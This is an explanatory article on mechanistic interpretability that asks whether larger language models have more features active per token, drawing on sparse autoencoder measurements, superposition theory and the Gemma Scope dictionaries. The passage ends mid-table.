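# Whether larger language models represent more features per token

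## What does it mean to count the features active on a token?

Researchers use the number of features active on each token to describe a language model's internal state. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, for example that the text is in French, that a quotation is still open, or that the current word is part of a surname. Most of these properties are absent from any one piece of text, and the few that are present are the active features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations neural networks perform, list the active features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Since 2023 they have applied it to models ranging from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) up to OpenAI's GPT-4. It is still hard to say whether a larger model has more features active at once than a smaller one, because the counts depend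 partly on how the researcher configures the tool.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and predicts the token that comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the sequence through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

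$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at one token after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term comes from processing each token separately. An activation is the value of the stream at a given layer and token.

The number of dimensions in this vector is the model width, $d$, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single feed-forward layer typically has $4d$ neurons, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have about 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their results to later layers.

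### Features as directions, and superposition

Most work on the subject assumes that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots$$

The weight $a_i$ is zero when feature $i$ is absent and otherwise grows with the feature's strength. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also argues that a layer can pick out a feature in one linear step if the feature is a direction, but would need several steps otherwise.

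"Toy Models of Superposition" offers only a loose definition of a feature. Defining it as any function of the input seemed too broad, and defining it as any property that people can understand seemed too narrow, since a network might discover something that people do not yet understand. The paper settles on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and concedes that this is slightly circular. This definition is also awkward for comparing models of different sizes, because it defines a small model's features by what a larger model would do.

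A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a model uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors showed this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

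Interference is easy to write down. Suppose that every direction has length 1 and that a later layer reads feature $i$ by taking the inner product of its direction with the activation. The result is

$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Each term is zero if the two directions are perpendicular or if feature $j$ is absent. The expected damage therefore depends on the angles and on how often each of the other features is present, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for the toy model. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps as the harmful ones, because they make an absent feature look present. The toy network can filter out negative overlaps because its last step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rare features can therefore be packed together with little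 expected interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between packing and interference using the matrix of all pairwise inner products, which is nearly diagonal when there is little compression and gains nonzero off-diagonal entries as more features share the space.

Because of superposition, a model's width doesn't tell researchers how many features it has, and individual dimensions of the residual stream are poor candidates for features. Researchers therefore have to find the feature directions some other way.

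### Sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treated the search as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing: given many vectors, find a large set of directions such that each vector is a combination of only a few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set from a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers into a much longer vector $z$ with $n$ numbers, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

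$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls these learned units latents to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to have. A latent may match a feature of the model, part of one, or a mixture of several, and the SAE is trained without checking which. The dictionary size $n$ is the total number of latents.

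Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$ and the sum of the entries of $z$ for $S$. This penalty grows with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so it shrinks every active latent below its proper value. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage, but they differ in a way that affects the count.

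A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The researcher picks $k$, and every token then gets $k$ active latents, whether it is a comma or a key legal term. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) used this design for dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

The JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of non-zero latents, so each extra latent adds the same penalty whatever its strength. The SAE can therefore use more latents on complex tokens than on simple ones, while $\lambda$ controls the average. On Gemma 2 9B, *Jumping Ahead* reports reconstructions at least as accurate as those of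 TopK for the same average number of active latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the successor collection for Gemma 3, changes the penalty to pull the average towards a target number, so the researcher chooses the average here too.

### Four measurements

The L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. Each latent adds to it the share of tokens on which that latent is active, so a few very common latents can make up much of the total. Rajamanoharan and his co-authors found that up to 0.06% of the latents in dictionaries of about 131,000 were active on more than 10% of tokens. Seventy such latents would add at least 7 to the L0. These common latents also tended to be harder to interpret than the rest.

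Density is the share of the dictionary active on a token, or L0 divided by the dictionary size $n$. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting false statements made by Gemma 2 9B, uses dictionaries of 131,072 latents with an average L0 of about 31. That gives a density of 0.024%, or one latent in roughly 4,200.

The other two measurements concern accuracy. Unexplained variance (FVU) compares the squared error of the SAE with the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$ over the whole dataset:

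$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than the trivial guess. To measure added loss, researchers replace the activation with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Added loss can be high even when FVU is low, because a small error may affect information the later layers need.

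Added loss also needs to be compared with a sensible baseline. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, they recovered 98.2% of the loss added by setting that activation to zero. Yet the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

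### A worked example

Take a model of width 3 and a dictionary of 5 directions, each of length 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder have no offsets and simply take the inner product of the activation with each direction. For the activation $x = (3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$ and a TopK SAE with $k = 2$, the values are:

| Latent | Direction | Inner product with x | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3 |
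| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 times direction 1 plus 2 times direction 3, or $(3, 0, 2)$. Two latents are active, so the L0 on this token is 2 and the density is 2/5, or 40%. The SAE misses only the middle coordinate, so the squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If the mean activation is zero, guessing the mean gives a squared error of $9 + 0.25 + 4 = 13.25$, and the unexplained share on this token is $0.25/13.25$, about 1.9%.

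A plain ReLU would have kept four latents, all but latent 4. The extra latents change the reconstruction to $(3, -0.28, 3.04)$ and raise the squared error to 1.69. Latent 5 is active only because its direction overlaps with direction 3. A trained encoder learns weights and offsets that suppress many of these false positives, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues give them as the reason for using thresholds.

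A second token has the activation $(0, 2, 0)$, which is exactly 2 times direction 2. TopK must still keep two latents, so it keeps latent 4, whose inner product is 1.6, as well as latent 2, and its squared error is 2.56. A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 1.8 keeps only latent 2 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. On the first token it keeps latents 1 and 3 as before, so its average L0 over the two tokens is 1.5, compared with 2 for TopK.

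Neither figure shows how many features the model had active on the first token, because both would be the same whether the missing 0.5 was a weak third feature or noise.

### Active, existing and shared

The statement that larger models represent more features can mean that more are active on each token, that more exist in total, or that the larger model has features which smaller ones lack. If $N$ is the number of features in a model and $p_j$ is the share of tokens on which feature $j$ is present, then the average number active is

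$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N = N \times \bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_j$. The number active can therefore stay level while the total grows, provided that features become rarer on average.

The average number of features active on a token, the total number of features in a model, and the number it shares with another model can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a small model has 1,000 features, each present on 1% of tokens, so that 10 are active on an average token. A larger model with the same 1,000 features, each present on 2% of tokens, has 20 active. Another larger model might keep those 1,000 features and add 1,000 more, with each of the 2,000 present on 0.5% of tokens, so that 10 are still active. A third model might also have 1,000 features and 10 active, but share only 500 of its features with the small model.

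Each quantity has a counterpart in a trained dictionary. L0 estimates the number active, dictionary size estimates the total, and the number of latents that match between two models' dictionaries estimates the number shared. These estimates are rough. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 30 million latents for three Gemma 2 models and expected many of them to overlap. A larger dictionary also often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Density is also only a rough estimate of $\bar{p}$. At an L0 of 50, density is 0.3% for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.005% for one of 1,048,576, even if both describe the same layer of the same model.

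A larger dictionary can also allow a lower L0. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, by giving every possible activation its own latent, but it would explain nothing. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents, $k$, approaches the width of the model. A count of active latents therefore means little without the dictionary size and reconstruction error.

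### The models

Much of the evidence on model size comes from families of open models, in which one developer releases a similar design in several sizes. Examples include Pythia, from EleutherAI, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, from Google DeepMind. Parameter counts for the Gemma models include the embeddings (the table of starting vectors for tokens) but not the image encoder in the larger Gemma 3 models.

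| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 12 | 768 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 42 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 46 | 4,608 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 18 | 640 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 26 | 1,152 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion | 34 | 2,560 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 48 | 3,840 |
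| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 billion | 62 | 5,376 |

The Gemma 2 figures come from Google DeepMind's report, *Gemma 2* (2024). For Gemma 3, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the parameter counts of the four larger models, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists their layers and widths. The smallest model's width comes from *head_dim in config*, a discussion page for that model on Hugging Face. Researchers have also compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, whose dimensions OpenAI has not published.

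Width grows much more slowly than the parameter count. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, the parameters increase 27-fold, the width 4.7-fold and the number of layers 2.4-fold. A "larger" model in these comparisons is deeper as well as wider, and often differs in its training too. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, but Google DeepMind trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, 9B on 8 trillion and 27B on 13 trillion. It also trained the 27B from scratch and the two smaller models by distillation, in which a model learns to copy a larger model's output probabilities. Any difference in features between Gemma 2 2B and 9B could as easily come from the fourfold increase in training text as from the extra width.

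## What does theory predict for a larger model?

The effect of size alone is hard to isolate by comparing real models, but theory can narrow down what to expect. The features that a small model lacks are probably rare, and rare features add little to the average number active per token. A wider residual stream can also hold more active features before they interfere too much to be told apart, though a model need not use that capacity. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect could be, but it uses made-up feature frequencies and random directions, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

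### Rare features add little to the count

The average number of features active on a token is the sum of $p_i$ over all features, where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active. Let $A(N)$ be this sum over the $N$ most common features. If a larger model adds rarer features, each one adds only a small term to the sum.

Suppose that the first ten features are present on every token and that $p_i = 10/i$ after that. The 100th feature is then present on 10% of tokens, and the millionth on one token in 100,000. The sum of $1/i$ grows like the natural logarithm, so

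$$A(N) \approx 10 + 10 \ln(N/10)$$

A model with 10,000 features has about 79 active on each token, and a model with 1,000,000 has about 125. A hundredfold increase in the total raises the number active by less than 60%.

If the tail falls faster, with $p_i = 31.6/i^{1.5}$ after the first ten features, the same hundredfold growth raises the count only from 28.9 to 29.4. A model with infinitely many features would have a count of 29.5.

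### Do models learn common features first?

The sum assumes that models acquire features in order of frequency. This idea comes from the quantization hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues behave similarly, dropping the least important features when they lack room for all of them.

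The hypothesis was meant to explain why a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model grows. Suppose that quantum $i$ is needed on a share of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A model that has learned the first $N$ quanta still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need the others, and the combined share of the others is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. The theory connects $N$ to model size by assuming that each quantum takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity, as summarized in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). On that assumption, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 features means a hundredfold increase in parameters, which is the step from Gemma 3 270M to Gemma 3 27B.

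The hypothesis also implies a ceiling on the number of quanta in use per token, because the loss can fall as $N^{-\alpha}$ only if $\alpha$ is positive, and the shares $p_i$ then have a finite sum. How soon a model approaches the ceiling depends on $\alpha$. The table gives the average number of features active for tails of the form $p_i = (10/i)^s$, where $s = 1 + \alpha$, again with ten features that are always present.

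| Exponent s | 10,000 features | 1,000,000 features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 203 | 738 | none |
| 1 | 79 | 125 | none |
| 1.07 | 64 | 89 | 152 |
| 1.34 | 36 | 38 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |

Nobody knows the right exponent for the features of a language model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suggest reading $\alpha$ off published scaling laws, which give 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study, corresponding to the exponents 1.07 and 1.34 in the table. They call this highly speculative because it treats the quanta of the 2023 theory as if they were features. According to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, token frequencies point to an exponent near 1. But each position in a text holds exactly one token, so token frequencies always add up to 1 and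 can suggest only how steep the tail is.

The frequencies of SAE latents lead to a different prediction. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they are active and measured how fast the frequency falls between the 100th and the 10,000th. The slopes were −0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of about 32,000. They take these slopes to imply an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. Under their own formula, however, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $s$ is 0.74 and 0.57 for the two dictionaries, and $\alpha$ is negative for both. If features were distributed like that, having a hundred times as many would more than triple the number active per token.

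This is weak evidence for such growth. The latents' frequencies sum to the L0, which the researcher controls, so the curve partly reflects that choice. Latents also split broad features, and in feature absorption a narrow latent takes over some of the tokens on which a broader latent should be active. Either effect can change the slope without any change in the model.

### Interference between active features

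The second calculation estimates how much interference the other active features add when a layer reads one of them. If the directions are random and have length 1, each overlap between two of them averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $k$ features active, all at strength 1, there are $k-1$ such errors. They partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, so the typical total is

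$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{d}}$$

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order of magnitude, $\sqrt{k/d}$, and derives the exact distribution for random directions.

With 50 active features, the typical interference is 0.31 at the width of Pythia-70m (512) and 0.12 at the width of Gemma 2 9B (3,584). The wider model could have about 344 features active before its interference reached 0.31. The number of features that can be active at a given level of interference therefore grows in proportion to width. Gemma 3 27B has 100 times the parameters of Gemma 3 270M but is only 8.4 times as wide, so it can have only 8.4 times as many features active.

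Typical interference understates the difficulty, because a later layer also has to distinguish absent features from present ones. Among a million absent features, the largest reading will be about five times the typical interference. With 50 features active, that reading is about 1.6 at width 512, well above the strength of a present feature, and about 0.6 at width 3,584.

Li and colleagues work out how wide a layer must be for a threshold to separate present from absent features without a single error. Their result covers logical combinations of features, such as "A and B". Applied to single features, with $N$ in total, their formula reduces to

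$$d \approx k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln (N-k)}\right)^2$$

The formula is exact only in the limit of many features, so its results are rough when there are few. For a total of a million features, it gives a limit of about 9 active features at width 512 and about 54 at width 3,584. The total matters much less than the number active, since cutting the total to 10,000 at the larger width raises the limit only from 54 to 69.

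### How many features can a given width hold?

The prediction depends on which combinations of features the layer must handle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that for a linear readout to work on every combination of $k$ active features out of $N$, a width of order $k^2 \log N$ is enough and nearly $k^2$ is necessary.

The short proof of the upper bound uses random directions in a space wide enough that no two overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. Even if the errors from all $k$ active features have the same sign, they add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The lower bound is harder to prove because the model may store a feature in one direction and read it with another. Garg and colleagues show that in a layer that is too narrow, some reading direction must overlap noticeably with at least $2k$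 stored features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those $k$ features together produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

Such worst cases may be very rare in text. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers random directions and requires the readout to work only with high probability for a given set of active features. Positive and negative overlaps then mostly cancel, and a width of order $k \log N$ is enough. The table compares the results for 50 active features out of a million. In the first two rows, every reading must be within 0.5 of the true value so that a threshold of 0.5 can distinguish a feature of strength 1 from an absent one.

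| Requirement | Source of the formula | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of 50 features | Garg and colleagues | about 550,000 is enough |
| A given combination, with 99% probability | Vompa | about 7,600 is enough |
| A random combination, in the limit of many features | Li and colleagues | about 3,200 |

The worst-case and typical results also differ in how much extra width helps. If a model must handle every combination of features, the number that can be active at once grows only with the square root of the width, so a model seven times wider can have about 2.6 times as many. If it must handle only typical combinations, it can have almost seven times as many. The typical case seems more relevant to a language model, whose training rewards average accuracy, but it is an imperfect match because features in real text do not occur together at random.

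In all these results, the *total* number of features can grow exponentially with width if the number active at once stays fixed, so width is unlikely to limit how many features a model can store. Computing the features may be harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, discusses a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to compute any task in a large family, such as any chosen list of "A and B" features. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, the number of features such a network can compute grows no faster than $d^2/\log d$ with width $d$. A sevenfold increase in width raises that limit about 37-fold, far less than exponential growth would. The limit does not apply to a network specialised for a single task.

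A more elaborate readout could also fit more active features into the same width. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order $k \log(N/k)$ is enough to recover *every* combination exactly if the decoder searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation. A standard SAE encoder cannot do this search because it applies only one linear map and a threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and an increasing activation function to a linear readout does not remove the nearly $k^2$ requirement. Vompa points out that transformers can carry out iterative decoding over several layers. A model could therefore use features packed too densely for a standard SAE to read, and the SAE would undercount them.

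### More features or less interference?

A model can use extra width to represent new features or to represent its existing ones with less interference. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this choice in a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average. Leaving out a feature adds the same error at any width, while including it creates interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. Narrow networks therefore represented only some of the features, and wider networks represented more, until at a critical width they represented all of them.

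The critical width grows in proportion to $k \ln(N/k)$, where $k$ is now the average number of features active in the data. This expression is about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000 and about 495 for 50 out of a million. The critical width is this value multiplied by a constant that depends on how much feature strengths vary. Beyond the critical width, additional dimensions only reduce interference, and the network's error falls roughly as $1/d$. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks represented the common ones first, as assumed in the sum of frequencies. But they tested only moderately uneven frequencies, and their features were independent.

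In this toy model, the data determines how many features are active. A wider network gets closer to that number but cannot exceed it. If language models are already past the critical width, a larger one would represent its features more cleanly but would not have more of them active.

Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in this second situation, which they call strong superposition. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output matrix has one vector per token in its vocabulary, and the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/d$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $d^{-0.91}$, close to the $1/d$ that their toy model predicts when every feature is represented.

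This evidence concerns tokens, though. A language model has to be able to output every token in its vocabulary, so even a small model benefits from having a usable vector for each one. It doesn't have to represent a particular legal doctrine, for example, so small models could represent all their tokens while leaving out many rarer and more abstract features.

### How a dictionary divides up its latents

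Even if a larger model does have more features, an SAE has to find them before anyone can count them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model SAE training as a problem of allocation: a dictionary has $n$ latents and must divide them among the features in the activations. If feature $i$ receives $n_i$ latents and then contributes an error $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it is present, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = n$$

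In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent represents it perfectly. A second latent for the same feature is useless, so the best dictionary of $n$ latents gives one to each of the $n$ most common features. Enlarging the dictionary adds rarer features in order of frequency, just as enlarging the model does in the quantization hypothesis. The number of active latents would then be $A(n)$, which depends on the dictionary's size as well as on what the model represents. Two models with different totals would give the same count if their dictionaries were too small to include the features that only one of them has.

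The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space, but the second assumption cannot hold exactly in superposition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derive a similar ordering without requiring perpendicular directions.

Some features may need more than one dimension, and these are called feature manifolds. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a position around a circle, which takes two dimensions. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle, each latent was active on a short arc, and together the latents covered the circle. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly reduced the loss, and this improvement could continue until there were dozens of latents.

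This can leave rarer features without a latent. Suppose that the error on each manifold falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ and that feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to another brings no gain, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, each manifold soon has enough latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds keep absorbing latents, and the number found grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 25 times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

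It is unclear whether this happens in language models. The SAEs kept using extra latents on hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength. When the strength varied, as it probably does in real features, they stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Michaud and colleagues also found evidence against heavy crowding in Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Only 10 to 100 latents in some dictionaries had a nearly identical neighbour, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Manifolds could still distort the count of features per token, because a single two-dimensional feature may have two latents active at once.

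### Assumptions that would change the predictions

Summing the frequencies assumes that each $p_i$ is a fixed property of the text, the same for every model. But a larger model might divide broad features into narrower ones. Suppose a small model has a feature for French text, present on 2% of tokens, and a larger model distinguishes French news, French fiction and other French. If the three narrow features *replace* the broad one, their frequencies still add up to 2%, and the average number of active features per token does not change. If the larger model also keeps the broad feature, the four frequencies add up to 4%. Repeating this at several levels of detail could raise the average considerably, even though each narrow feature is rare.

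A larger model might also keep track of the same property for longer. If a topic comes up once every 1,000 tokens, its feature is active on 0.1% of tokens if it switches off immediately, but on 5% if it stays active for 50 tokens. In the $10/i$ example, doubling the share of tokens on which each feature is active, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the number of active features per token from 79 to about 144 without adding any new features. This is a larger increase than multiplying the total number of features by 100 produces.

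Models may also not learn features in order of frequency. A small model might lack some common features because they are hard to compute, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic or whether an argument is valid. If a larger model gained 50 such features, each present on 20% of tokens, its average number of features per token would rise by 10. Under the $10/i$ tail, it would need to multiply its total number of features by about 2.7 to get the same increase from rare ones.

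The interference calculation depends on features having equal strengths and random directions. With unequal strengths, the typical interference is $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2/d}$, so one feature of strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features of strength 1. A wide model with a few very strong features could therefore have less room for other features than a narrower model without them. Training can also produce better directions than random ones. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that rarely occur together point in opposite directions with little harm, while features that often occur together overlap in ways that make both easier to read. A model with features arranged like this could have more of them active at a given width than the random-direction formula allows.

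## Do dictionaries trained on larger models use more latents per token?

Published figures do not show whether dictionaries trained on larger models use more latents per token. Whoever trains a dictionary largely determines its L0, the average number of latents active per token. A fair comparison would therefore need dictionaries of the same size, trained the same way at the same relative depth in several models, along with their reconstruction errors. Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope collections come closest to meeting these conditions. In the 2024 collection, the L0s for models of 2 billion to 27 billion parameters largely overlap. In the 2025 collection, the developers targeted the same L0s for every model.

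### The same targets for every size

McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on five Gemma 3 models, from 270M to 27B parameters. At every layer of every model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 260,000 latents, with L0 targets of 10 and 100. At four layers in each model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, they also trained residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million latents, with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150.

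To reach these targets, they used the penalty

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L^*}\,(L - L^*)^2$$

where $L$ is the number of active latents and $L^*$ is the target. With a target of 50, having 100 latents active incurs a penalty of 100λ, the same as under the original Gemma Scope penalty of λ per latent. Having 50 active incurs no penalty, and having 25 active incurs 25λ, so training pushes the number up as well as down. A dictionary for the 27B model and one for the 270M model should therefore both end up near 50, however many features the two models have active.

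An effect of model size could still appear in the reconstruction error. If a larger model had more features active, 50 latents would probably leave more of its activations unexplained. McDougall and colleagues published the curve of error against L0 only for Gemma 3 1B, but the dictionaries for all five models are public, so anyone with enough computing power to run the other four could measure their curves.

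The result would need careful interpretation, because a dictionary of 65,536 latents has 102 latents per dimension of the 270M model's residual stream but only 12 per dimension of the 27B model's. If the larger model also has more features in total, its error could be higher because the dictionary has no latents for the rarer ones, rather than because each token has more features. Repeating the measurement with larger dictionaries would help to separate these explanations. If the gap between the models shrank as the dictionaries grew, missing latents would be the more likely cause.

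The targets reflect what is convenient to study. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents with L0s of 30 to 60 for most people who want to find features connected to a model's behaviour. These L0s are not estimates of how many features are active in a Gemma 3 model.

The L0s are also hard to compare with those of the 2024 collection. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on very common latents, and a strong version of it eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The 2024 dictionaries still contain such latents, so an L0 of 50 may not mean the same thing in the two collections.

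### How Gemma Scope varied the penalty

In the 2024 collection, L0 was an outcome of training. For each model, layer and dictionary size, Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs with different values of λ and recorded the resulting L0s. Raw activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so the same λ would enforce sparsity more strongly in some layers than in others. The team therefore divided the activations at each location by a constant that made their average squared length 1.

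After this scaling, λ has a simple interpretation. Suppose that a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others in use and that its strength is $a$. Leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the squared error, while using it adds λ to the penalty, so using it pays off when

$$a^2 > \lambda$$

At λ = 0.0006, a latent must account for at least 0.06% of the average squared length, so its strength must be at least about 2.4% of a typical activation's length. When λ is the same across models, L0 is roughly the number of components above this minimum size.

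Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 0.0006, and all had an L0 of about 50. This suggests that a twofold mismatch in dictionary size has little effect on L0 when comparing models at the same λ, but that may not hold at other layers or in other models.

Scaling activations to equal length does not make λ fully comparable between models. The squared length includes the mean activation, which the SAE can reproduce with its decoder offset, using no latents. If the mean makes up half of the squared length in one model and a fifth in another, then at λ = 0.0006 a latent must explain 0.12% of the variance in the first model but only 0.075% in the second. The second model's dictionary could have a higher L0 for that reason alone.

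A trained dictionary's L0 also depends on the scale of the activations, so L0 can differ between two models because their activations differ in length. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version. When they rescaled the instruction-tuned model's activations to match the average length of the base model's, the L0 of individual dictionaries fell, and the tradeoff between L0 and error became very slightly worse.

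### Three models at half depth

The collection contains one set of dictionaries that matches in size and relative depth across all three Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries of 131,072 latents at layer 12 of the 2B model, layer 20 of the 9B and layer 22 of the 27B. They number layers from 0, so each of these layers is exactly halfway through its network. For the 27B, they trained dictionaries of only this size, and at only three layers.

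The table draws on three of Google's Hugging Face repositories, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* and *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, which store the dictionaries in folders named after their L0s. The dictionaries in the 2B row are twice as large as the others, and the last row adds a later layer of the 27B model.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Dictionary size | L0s of the released dictionaries |
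|---|---|---|---|---|
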